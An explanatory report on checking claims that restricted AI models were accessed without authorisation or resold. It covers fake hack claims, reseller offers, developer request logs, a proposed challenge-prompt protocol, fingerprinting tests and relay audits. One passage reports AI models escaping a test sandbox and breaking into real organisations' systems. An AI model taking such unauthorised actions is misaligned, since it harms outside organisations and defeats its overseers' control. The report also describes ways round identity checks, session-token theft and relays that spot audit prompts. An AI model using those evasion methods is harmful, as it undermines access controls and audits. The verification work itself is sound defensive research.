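A group calling itself Mogilevich shows how fraudsters can make money from publicity. In February 2024 it claimed to have hacked Epic Games, maker of the video game Fortnite, and taken 189 gigabytes of data, including passwords, payment details and source code. It offered the data to Epic or any other buyer and set a deadline. Epic replied that it had found no evidence of a hack. Within days the group admitted inventing the hack and described its members as "professional fraudsters".

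Mogilevich said it had used famous names to become known quickly and that it meant to rob other criminals. It said it had sold would-be hackers access to attack software that didn't exist and taken $85,000 from someone who wanted data from the drone maker DJI. These claims also deserve caution, because the group had just admitted to lying and had reason to exaggerate its success. But the admission fits with Epic's failure to find a break-in. It also shows that a fraudster can profit from claiming to have hacked a company even if the company never pays.

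A claimant who demands money from a developer relies on the developer's fear of bad publicity or uncertainty about its own systems. The claimant needs little more than the time to write a threat and perhaps prepare some screenshots. A developer is harder to fool than a private buyer because it can search its records, but the search takes time, and news of the claim may spread before it is finished.

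False claims are also easier to make just after a credible report. The supposed dashboards from inside Anthropic may be an example. Bloomberg's readers already thought Anthropic's access controls had failed, so whoever posted the dashboards did not need to persuade them that this was possible. No one is publicly known to have demanded payment from Anthropic over the dashboards, so the motive remains unclear.

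### The Mythos offers of June 2026

The best-known claims that someone was reselling Mythos came in two waves. The first concerned a model identifier, "claude-oceanus-v1-p", which people noticed in Anthropic's developer console on 3 June. *Anthropic's Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that outside testers received access that day, and that somebody allegedly resold it within hours through a Chinese relay for $16 per million input tokens. Anthropic then reportedly paused the testers' access. The article gave no source for either claim.

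Other outlets were more careful. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* separated Anthropic's announcements from third-party reports, and found no company statement confirming the resale or the pause. TestingCatalog covered the identifier and the sample pictures but did not mention resale. *Anthropic Mythos / Oceanus Rumor* (2026), a personal blog post from 8 June, listed the resale, the pause and the price as unconfirmed. By then the price claim had changed. Cyber Security News had given $16 as a reseller's price, but the blog listed it as a rumour about what Anthropic itself would charge, along with $80 per million output tokens.

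On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved users and Claude Fable 5 to the public. The timing makes it plausible that Oceanus was a test version of a real model, but not much more likely that the resale offer was genuine, since the identifier had been visible for days and anyone could have copied it into an advertisement.

The second wave came about three days after the launch, when people posting on the link-sharing site Digg said that Chinese resellers were offering the newest version of Mythos at ¥175 per million input tokens. They presented the model's specifications as leaked information, but *Behold Mythos!* records that Mythos 5's price and its limit of one million input tokens had been public since the launch. Anyone can quote a price or list specifications without having access to the model.

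The official prices at the time help interpret both offers. WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access* (2026) gives the rates for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model then available to the public. Anthropic's *claude fable 5 mythos 5* gives the launch price of the new models.

| Model and seller | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, official | $5 |
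| Claude Mythos Preview, official, for approved users | $25 |
| "Oceanus", alleged resale from 3 June | $16 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, official from 9 June | $10 |
| "Newest Mythos", alleged resale in mid-June | ¥175, or about $25 |

The $16 price was 36% less than approved users paid for Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model with a published price on 3 June. It was also more than three times the price of Opus 4.8, and Cyber Security News called it a premium rate. Either a fraudster or a reseller with a tester's free access could have made money at that price.

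The later price of ¥175 is stranger. If the offer was for Mythos 5, the reseller was asking two and a half times the official price in a market where ordinary Claude access sells at a 70–90% discount. Scarcity could explain this, because people without approval could not buy Mythos 5 from Anthropic at any price. But ¥175 is also exactly seven times the $25 figure for Mythos Preview. It could have come from an honest reseller who kept an old price after the launch, or from somebody who invented the offer and took the figure from Anthropic's website.

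Dishonest resellers had an unusually good substitute in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens, so a reseller who paid full price and sold it as Mythos for $25 would have kept $15, and more if the access came from discounted accounts. The buyer would have received excellent answers on most tasks. Fable's safeguards might have revealed the fraud by blocking a security question that Mythos would answer, but the seller could have blamed a temporary fault.

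Nobody appears to have published a test purchase from either wave, and Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed or denied either offer. The evidence for the ¥175 offer therefore consists of posts repeating a price, which is not enough to show that Mythos was on sale or that any particular reseller was lying.

### Resellers with real accounts

The main objection to presuming fraud is that many resellers supply what they advertise. Okta found that Poison Claude sent its customers' prompts to Anthropic and returned the answers. Nearly all of its users were active, which would be surprising if it took money and delivered nothing, though this doesn't rule out that it occasionally substituted another model. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a relay customer calls the service a "lifeline" to the best models and describes Claude Opus 4.8 on sale at a tenth of its price. The customer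 knew about the risks to users' data, so buyers aren't always naive.

Resellers can also adapt to new checks. When Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, Qian heard that agents were recruiting people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person. Her evidence for this comes from informal conversations and desk research. If what she heard is true, the same method might work against the identity checks for the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Resellers would then find restricted models easier to obtain than in April, when Anthropic approved only organisations.

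Thieves can also take over someone else's access. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes malicious programs that copy API keys and session tokens, the small files that keep a user signed in. A thief who reuses a token can often avoid entering a password or passing a second check. Criminals collect so many of these keys and tokens that they give some away as free samples. Thousands of people are approved to use Mythos, so it would not be surprising if one of their computers were infected. A seller might then hold a working Mythos account without having planned to get one.

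A particular offer may be real even if most offers are fraudulent. Suppose that 95 of every 100 offers of Mythos access are false (an invented figure, since nobody has counted them). A buyer who knows nothing else should refuse to pay, and a journalist should not report that Mythos is on sale. But the sellers behind the other five offers would have access, and each could be serving many customers.

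The strength of the presumption should therefore depend on who is applying it. Buyers should almost always presume fraud, because even a seller with a genuine account can copy their prompts, switch models after the first week or lose the account the next day. A journalist can reasonably wait until an independent person has bought access and tested it on tasks the seller could not have foreseen, which would meet the standard for a witnessed demonstration.

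A developer should be slower to dismiss an offer. Investigating a false advertisement would take Anthropic's security staff some hours, but ignoring a genuine one may let strangers go on using the model to find flaws in other people's software. The developer can also look for signs that a buyer never sees, such as one approved account suddenly sending requests at all hours on unrelated subjects.

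## The case for relying on the developer's own records

A developer can often answer questions about access that a reporter or a buyer cannot. Every request to a model on the developer's computers has to pass through a system that checks which account sent it and which model to run. Outsiders see only the text that comes back. Some people therefore argue that only the party running the model can settle a claim that somebody has used it.

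The April 2026 case supports this argument. Bloomberg's demonstration did not show whether the source had permission to use Mythos, how many others had joined in, or how long and for what purpose they had used it. Anthropic might be able to answer all of these questions from its records.

Records can also distinguish Claude Mythos 5.2 from Fable 5.2, its near-identical public version, because Anthropic's systems must tell the two apart to apply Fable's extra safeguards.

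### From a session to a person

A request record can contain several items that help an investigator.

| Item | What it can help to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account or API key | Which organisation's permission the user relied on | Several people may share it |
| Time | Whether a request fits the claimed session | The claimant may give the wrong time or time zone |
| Model name | Which model answered | The developer may use an internal code name |
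| Network address | Roughly where the request came from | A relay hides the user's own address |
| Prompt and answer | What the user asked for and received | The developer may have deleted the text, or never held it |

The investigator starts with whatever the claimant has revealed about a session, such as a video with a visible clock. If the developer still has the text of the requests, searching it for one unusual sentence may identify the account.

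Request times can sometimes identify an account even when the developer no longer has the text of the requests. Suppose 5,000 people use a restricted model, and each sends 200 requests at random moments during the same eight-hour day. Each person has about a 34% chance of sending at least one request in any particular minute. If a video shows requests in five different minutes, about 23 accounts will match by coincidence. With ten different minutes, the expected number of coincidental matches falls to about 0.1, so an account that matches is probably the right one. Real requests come in bursts, which makes coincidences harder to estimate, but a long recording can still greatly narrow the search.

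The developer can trace an account to an organisation because it knows whom it approved, but it usually needs the organisation's help to identify the person. A vendor may connect its whole staff to the model through a single API key. The developer then sees only the key, and the vendor has to check its own sign-in logs to find out which employee was using it. The network address may point to the vendor's office or to somebody's home. An internet provider can match a home network address to a subscriber, but will usually require a legal order first.

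This search tells the investigator whose sign-in was used, but not who used it. The employee may have typed the requests, lent a friend the password or had it stolen. If the same account sends requests from two distant cities within ten minutes, sharing or theft is likely.

Anthropic seems to have made at least some progress in dealing with unauthorised access in April. Fortune (2026), relying on Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group of unauthorised users still had access. Five days later, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for the state's public bodies, relayed Anthropic's report that it had revoked the access. Somebody must have either found the accounts involved or shut the vendor environment to everyone, but the bulletin gives no details of how Anthropic revoked the access.

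### The challenge prompt

An investigator can do little with a claimant's vague memory of an old session. A challenge prompt avoids this problem by creating a new session that the developer should be able to find. The method is only a proposal, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a restricted model.

1. An independent party, such as a researcher whom both sides accept, writes a harmless request that nobody has sent before. It might ask for a short story containing six words picked at random from a list of 7,776. There are about 2 × 10²³ possible sequences, so nobody else will have sent the same one by chance.
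2. The independent party publishes a hash of the request, which is a short code computed from the text. Readers cannot work out the request from the hash, but they can later confirm that nobody changed the wording.
3. The claimant sends the request to the model within an agreed period, perhaps an hour, and gives the answer to the independent party.
4. The independent party then gives the developer the request, but not the answer. The developer searches for the request under the restricted model's name, and afterwards under the names of its other models.
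5. The developer reports whether it found the request, when it arrived, which model answered and whether the account had approval. It also hands over the answer from its own records. The independent party compares the two answers and publishes the result, with a description of the records that the developer searched.

Comparing the answers makes it harder for either side to cheat. Language models usually word a story differently each time, so two identical stories almost certainly come from the same session. The developer could not easily invent a match without having seen the claimant's copy, and the claimant could not send the request to Mythos while showing the independent party an answer from somewhere else.

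The same method would work without the reseller's knowledge. An independent buyer could send a challenge prompt through the reseller, who could not easily tell it from an ordinary request. At the ¥175 per million input tokens that resellers were allegedly charging in June, a 200-token request would have cost about half a US cent, plus the charge for the answer. The buyer would need the developer's permission beforehand, because the test would otherwise be an unauthorised use.

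A claimant who knows about the test has good reason to refuse it. If the claim is true, the search will lead the developer to the account, and the developer will close it. A fraudster would refuse as well, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

### Why a match proves more than a failed search

A match under the restricted model's name proves that the claimant got the request through to that model. This is better evidence of which model answered than a reporter could get from a demonstration.

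A match in the developer's records does not prove that the claimant lacked permission, or even had an account. An approved friend could have sent the request on the claimant's behalf. The developer can ask the account's owner, but a friend who broke the rules may lie. The match also covers only one request, so the developer would have to examine the account's earlier requests to learn what the claimant did before.

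The developer's records can also show that a request went to a different model. If the developer finds the request logged under Fable, the reseller was selling a public model as a restricted one.

A search of the developer's records that finds no match is harder to interpret than one that finds a match. The claimant may have been lying, or a relay may have sent the request to another company's model. But the relay may instead have translated or reworded the request before passing it to the genuine model, in which case a search for the exact text would miss it. The request may also have gone through a cloud provider whose records the developer cannot search, or the developer may have searched badly.

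Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can search 70% of the requests to its restricted model. A search will then find a match for 70% of genuine claims and almost no false ones. Someone who thought a claim was 50% likely to be true should be almost certain of it after a match, but should lower their estimate only to 23% after a failed search. If the developer could search 99% of the requests, a failed search would lower the estimate to 1%. A developer that reports finding nothing should therefore also report what share of the model's traffic it could search.

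### Where the records run out

The developer may not have direct access to much of a restricted model's traffic, because the text stays with Amazon or Google or, under Anthropic's planned safeguards for businesses, with the customer. Anthropic can ask them to search it, but a cloud company may need its customers' consent. An approved company may be glad to help if it suspects one of its own employees, but may be reluctant if it fears losing access to the model.

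Anthropic keeps most text for no more than 30 days, which limits the time it has to check a claim. If that limit had applied in April, the text of a session on launch day would have been kept until 7 May. Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, which would have left Anthropic 16 days to find and preserve the text.

A developer could reduce this problem by storing a hash of each request for longer than the request itself. It could then check for a challenge prompt without having kept the customer's words. But the check would fail if a relay had altered even one character, and it would not work for an old session whose exact text nobody remembers.

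Shared accounts make it harder to identify a person, even if the developer has kept every request. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm, blamed "shared credentials" at a contractor for the April access. Brown was commenting on published reports, and Bloomberg's source had their own permission, so he may be wrong. But if ten employees share one sign-in, the developer's records will show the same account for all ten, and for any outsider who has the password. The investigator then has to separate them by network address, working hours or subject matter, which is guesswork if they all connect through the same office.

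Request records don't help detect the theft or use of stolen weights, because thieves who run their own copy never send the developer a request. The developer would have to look for signs that somebody had copied the files, such as an unusually large transfer out of its storage.

Records are useful only if somebody reviews them. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found six in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three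 affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The review covered transcripts of Anthropic's own tests, not customers' requests, so it is not evidence that the company could find an intruder among its customers as quickly. It does show that a developer's records can contain the answer to a question for months before anyone thinks to ask it. With customers' text, a three-month delay would usually mean that the records containing the answer had been deleted.

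### Who checks the developer

The obvious objection is that the developer has a stake in the result. A company that restricts a model because it is dangerous will be embarrassed to find unauthorised users, and may lose customers. It may therefore search less thoroughly than it could, or describe its findings flatteringly. A developer can also benefit from finding misuse. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of misusing Claude, and evidence from its account records helps its case. The result deserves most trust when it is unwelcome to the company, as with Anthropic's report that it had revoked access in April, which implies that the access had existed.

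The independent party can make a false report riskier for the developer by adding controls. Suppose four approved customers each send a challenge prompt on the same day as the claimant, and the developer receives all five prompts without being told which is the claimant's. If it hides one match at random, there is an 80% chance that it will hide a customer's request, and the independent party will know. Account details might reveal the claimant, which would lower that chance. Controls also test how well an honest developer's search works. If the search misses two of the four customers' requests, its failure to find the claimant's request is weak evidence against the claim.

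An outside auditor could go further and watch the search. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its test incidents by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that METR would have access to all the transcripts. Giving an outsider the same access to customers' requests would be harder to justify, because they contain other companies' secrets. But to check a challenge prompt, the auditor needs to see only one request and how the developer searched for it.

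Developers will soon have outside auditors, but it is unclear whether the auditors will see request records. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the findings.

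These controls mainly cover how models behave. Companies are supposed to monitor what their models can do and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. Mascellino mentions no control on who may use a restricted model, and no right for the auditor to inspect customers' requests. A company could reasonably treat unauthorised use as part of the cybersecurity risk it has to monitor and let the auditor examine samples of its records, but it could also leave the subject out.

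Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out a related gap in the accord: it does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped to design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it avoids the main risks. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the omissions she describes are real. She also argues that readers of an audit need to know what the auditor left out. A favourable report under the accord would not help to check a claim of unauthorised access if the auditor never looked at access.

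The timetable does not help much either. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The audits have no set completion date. Even a thorough annual audit would be a poor way to check a particular claim, because most of the text would be gone before the auditor arrived. An auditor on call who could supervise a search within days would be more useful.

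Records from a vendor or cloud host offer another check. If a vendor's log shows an employee signing in at 14:02, Amazon's bill shows 900 tokens at 14:03 and Anthropic's record shows a request of the same size, a false account would require all three companies to be wrong or dishonest. Vendors and hosts are not fully independent, because a vendor wants to keep its contract, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell access to its models. Still, a record is harder to suppress when another company holds a matching one.

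A developer could give its findings to a government body in confidence, including details that it would not publish. But receiving a company's statement is different from checking it, as the California bulletin shows. In it, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center repeated Anthropic's report about the revoked access but did not guarantee the bulletin's accuracy. The bulletin relied on published reports for its count of three unauthorised users, and it dated the release of Mythos Preview to 14 April, a week after the actual date. There is no sign that the Center's staff had seen any request records.

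The bulletin also points to a state channel for reporting safety incidents involving the most advanced AI models. A report sent that way would still be the developer's own account. An agency with the legal power to demand records could do much more by comparing those held by the developer, the vendor and the cloud host. It would need to order all three to preserve their records as soon as it heard of a credible claim, before the routine deletions began.

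## Can outputs show which model is answering?

A developer can look up which model answered a request, but it may not publish the result. Everyone else has to work from the answers. If a model's answers have recognisable traits, an outsider could check a claim without the developer's help, or test a reseller without the reseller knowing. Researchers have built several tests of this kind, mainly for customers who suspect that a provider has substituted a different model.

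Almost all of these tests need a reference sample, which is a set of answers known to come from the genuine model. Anyone can collect one from a public model, but only the developer and approved users can collect one from a restricted model.

### Asking the model its name

Developers train many models to identify themselves by name when asked. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to several open models 500 times each. The models usually gave their family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind, but not which model in the family they were. When asked about details such as their number of parameters, they were right less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a figure.

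The researchers then gave three of the models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, made by Meta. All three became much less likely to identify themselves correctly, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

In September 2024, users tried to find out which model was behind Reflection 70B, a free model said to beat much larger ones. Matt Shumer, head of the AI company HyperWrite, had announced it. The files he released performed worse than advertised, but a private online version did better. Some users compared that version's answers with those of other models and concluded that it was really Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They noticed, for example, that the word "Claude" went missing from its answers. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied that the service had ever used Claude. The users could make the comparison because Claude 3.5 Sonnet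 was open to the public.

### Fingerprints

Fingerprinting relies on patterns that appear in a model's answers whatever name it gives itself. LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends a service a short list of questions that different models tend to answer differently. It converts the answers into a list of numbers and compares that list with those stored for known models. Its best guess is the known model whose list is closest.

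Even one-word answers can help show which model is answering. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models trivial questions in four languages, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and which numbers they pick most differs from one model to another. Bruckner found that one company's flagship model, sold under the company's own brand, gave answers indistinguishable from those of Qwen, a family of open models from China.

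A fingerprint can change even when the same model is answering. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of fingerprinting methods, lists causes including random variation in the answers, different system prompts, safety policies that block some requests, and updates to the model. A contractor's software may well add its own system prompt, so answers that came from Mythos through a vendor environment could fail a fingerprint test.

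### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Cai and colleagues used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which depends on how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

MMD² = average similarity within set P + average similarity within set Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

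Suppose a tester repeatedly asks the genuine model and a suspect service to name a colour. The genuine model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time, while the suspect gives each answer half the time. The similarity of two answers is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ.

- Two answers from the genuine model are the same with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two answers from the suspect are the same with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
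- One answer from each is the same with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be zero if both gave "blue" equally often. For longer answers, Cai and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where two answers had the same token.

The tester still has to rule out chance. This is usually done by mixing all the answers together, splitting them at random into two new sets and recalculating MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. If the tester had only ten answers from each source, with eight "blue" answers from one and five from the other, about 35% of the shuffles would produce a gap at least that large, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 100 answers from each source in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce such a gap.

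A large MMD shows that the two sources behave differently, but not why. A small one may only mean that the tester collected too few answers or asked questions that different models answer similarly.

### Benchmark scores and token probabilities

A tester can also give the suspect service a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions with known answers, and compare its score with the genuine model's. This catches a much weaker substitute if the questions are hard enough. On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 42.93%, so a tester who used only GPQA could easily miss that one had been substituted for the other. On the harder AIME mathematics competition, they scored 14.44% and 3.33%.

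A dishonest service can also recognise published benchmark questions and well-known identity questions, and send only those to the genuine model.

Token probabilities contain much more information than text. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token it might choose, and some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities. In the colour example, the log probability of "blue" would be about −0.22 for the genuine model (the natural logarithm of 0.8) and about −0.69 for the suspect. A single request could reveal a difference that would otherwise take dozens of answers to establish. Differences between computers can shift the numbers slightly, so the tester has to allow some tolerance.

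Cai and colleagues concluded that comparing token probabilities gives stronger guarantees than tests based on text, but only if the API reports those probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API reported them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's reported none. A tester would therefore have no genuine Claude probabilities to compare with those from a supposed Mythos service.

### What the CISPA audit found

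The best-known audit of resold access is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a team based at CISPA. The team identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, it audited three of the services, testing the same eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one service).

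Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed the LLMmap fingerprint check because the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. The researchers explicitly limited their findings on identity to the three services they tested, though some retellings apply the 45.83% to all 17. They did not test any Claude models.

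The table lists the eleven failures. The letters are the paper's labels for the three services.

| Advertised model | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which does less reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | Another DeepSeek version |
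| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

Some of these results look like ordinary fraud, such as a small open model sold as GPT-4o-mini. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same developer. A seller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that swap, although service A could have afforded it because it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 45.83% therefore can't be taken as the share of endpoints that supplied a cheaper model.

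The two supposed GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is much smaller than they would expect from such a small model. LLMmap picks the closest model in its database, so it will name the wrong one if the model actually running is missing. The fingerprints are therefore better evidence that these endpoints differed from the official GPT-5 than that they were running GLM-4-9B.

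The team also checked its methods on six endpoints it had set up, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly failed the honest ones in 3% of trials and wrongly passed the dishonest ones in 5%, so an honest endpoint was about 19 times as likely to pass as a dishonest one. A two-sample test did worse, missing 18.67% of substitutions. LLMmap might miss more substitutions when the substitute model isn't in its database.

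The largest gap in performance came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but all three services scored about 37%, a shortfall of up to 47.21 percentage points. On a set of legal questions, the services fell 40 to 43 points short. The researchers suspect that the services were using the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off, which would give customers the right model but worse answers.

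Those two problems are very different for someone checking a claim of access. If a relay cuts the genuine Mythos's reasoning and a person gets weak answers as a result, that person has still reached Mythos.

### Near-identical substitutes and trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues tested whether outsiders could detect quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with less precision so that it is cheaper to run. This is a harder problem than most of those in the CISPA audit, because a quantised model keeps most of its ability and its answers change only slightly.

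The researchers first trained programs to recognise the quantised versions by their writing style, using 10,000 examples from each version. The programs were right about half the time, no better than chance. In an earlier study, a similar method was about 98% accurate with unrelated models and about 80% accurate with models of different sizes from the same series.

The MMD test also performed poorly on the smaller models. It usually detected complete substitution by a quantised version in about 5% of trials, no better than its false-alarm rate, and never in more than 20%. It worked better on larger models, but a service could make it less effective by still sending some requests to the original model.

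These failures matter a great deal to customers who pay for full precision, but less for claims about restricted models, because somebody running a quantised Mythos would still have Mythos. A fraudster is much more likely to substitute a different model, and fingerprints are best at detecting that kind of substitution.

Because text-based tests are so limited, Cai and colleagues argued for checking the hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner cannot easily alter. The process that lets a customer check it is called attestation:

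1. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the hash against one that the developer has published for the genuine model.

If both match, the customer knows which model is loaded without judging its answers. Changing the weights, even by quantising them, would change the hash. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights.

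Attestation needs suitable hardware, slows the model somewhat and requires the service's cooperation. A company that hosts models legally might provide it to win customers. But an unauthorised reseller of Mythos does not control Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic has little reason to help the reseller prove that the model is genuine.

### Newer tests

Several 2026 papers describe cheaper or more sensitive text-based tests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five simple prompts that ask a model to choose from a list of items such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester sends each prompt 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official service to the same prompt. A chi-squared test measures the difference for each prompt, and a formula combines the five results.

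The researchers tried this on 16 recent models, covering all 240 ways of selling one as another. For the four models they studied closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. It could also tell Sonnet 5.5 from Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests it would catch a seller who passed off one as the other. An audit of Sonnet 5.5 cost about 5 cents, after a one-off cost of 96 cents for the reference sample.

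Changing the system prompt or another setting sometimes made a genuine model fail the test. A service could also pass the test by recognising the five prompts and sending them to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with services that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs the genuine model and scores how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

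With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had at least a 69% chance, in 13 of 16 trials, of detecting a service that took 10% of its answers from a substitute model. Versions of MMD and an older rank-based test, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate differences, never detected a 10% swap. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one trial, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The tester must also have the model's weights, as with the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For Mythos, that would limit the test to Anthropic or someone who had stolen the weights.

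*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents SWAP, a method that checks whether a relay provides the level of reasoning the customer paid for, without needing a reference sample. The tester sends each problem twice, once with high reasoning effort and once with low. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. Ignoring ties, the high-effort answer would then have less than a 1% chance of being better seven times in a row.

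Six of the seven commercial relays tested with SWAP failed on at least one model. SWAP could therefore help investigate the poor Gemini results in the CISPA audit. But it cannot identify a model, because a seller could answer every request for Mythos with a cheaper model, use more reasoning for the high-effort requests, and still pass.

Another approach uses the token count that a service reports for a prompt, since models split text into tokens differently. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found that this worked perfectly on the data used to develop the method. On new data, the method could assess only half of the cases, and among those it recognised only half of the related models. Other fingerprinting methods could also do worse on new data if their developers tune and test them on the same models.

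### Without a reference sample

A tester who suspects that a seller is labelling Claude Sonnet as Claude Opus can buy access to both from Anthropic and compare their outputs with the seller's. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders had nothing to compare with a supposed Mythos session.

The outsider could still have tried to rule Mythos out. If the answers had closely matched those of Claude Opus or Qwen, the claim would probably have been false. If they had matched no public model, they could have come from Mythos, a retrained public model, or a public model with an unusual system prompt. They could also have come from another unreleased Claude model, since Bloomberg's source said the group could use several.

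An approved user could supply the missing sample of Mythos 5.2's answers. Miao and colleagues' method needs only 5,000 answers to harmless questions like "pick a colour", so the sample would not reveal anything dangerous. Mythos 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so the sample should cost about $4 if its answers are as short as Sonnet 5.5's. Anthropic could also collect a sample itself and give it to an independent tester.

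Publishing the sample would make cheating easier. A seller could program a relay to recognise the questions and pick "blue" as often as Mythos does. The tester should therefore keep the questions secret and replace them from time to time, which requires continued help from someone with approved access. Readers would also have to trust that the sample came from Mythos.

### One model under two names

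Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, the public release of Fable 5 in June 2026 gave outsiders a partial reference for Mythos. Anyone can collect answers from Fable 5.2 and compare them with those from a service that claims to offer Mythos 5.2. If the answers to simple questions clearly differ under the same settings, the claim is doubtful.

A match with the restricted model's outputs does not confirm the claim, because the service may be using Fable, which should give the same range of answers to harmless questions. Collecting more answers to such questions would not help.

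Fable 5 and Mythos differ mainly in their safeguards. When Fable 5's safety systems flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, Anthropic's weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the rest Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos.

An official service can answer with a different model from the one the customer selected. Anthropic at first did not tell users when Fable downgraded certain requests about developing advanced AI. After complaints, it apologised and made the change visible, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable or a weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench,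 the fallback rate was 100%.

When Fable 5 returned in July after the US export order, users complained that it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says that an outside testing firm took a day to find the cause: the model was unchanged, but the safety system was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A reference sample collected from Fable could therefore include another model's answers unless it excludes questions that might trigger the safeguards.

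The safeguards also affect benchmark scores. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through text commands. paddo notes that the cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The gap is too small to identify either model from a handful of tasks.

A tester could try to use the safeguards to tell Fable and Mythos apart. The tester would write a harmless request that reliably triggers Fable's fallback to a weaker model, such as one about a flaw in a toy program, and add a simple question like "pick a colour". Over many repetitions, the mix of colours from the public Fable service should resemble the weaker model's, while the mix from Mythos should resemble Fable's usual one. This would work even if a reseller had removed the fallback notice.

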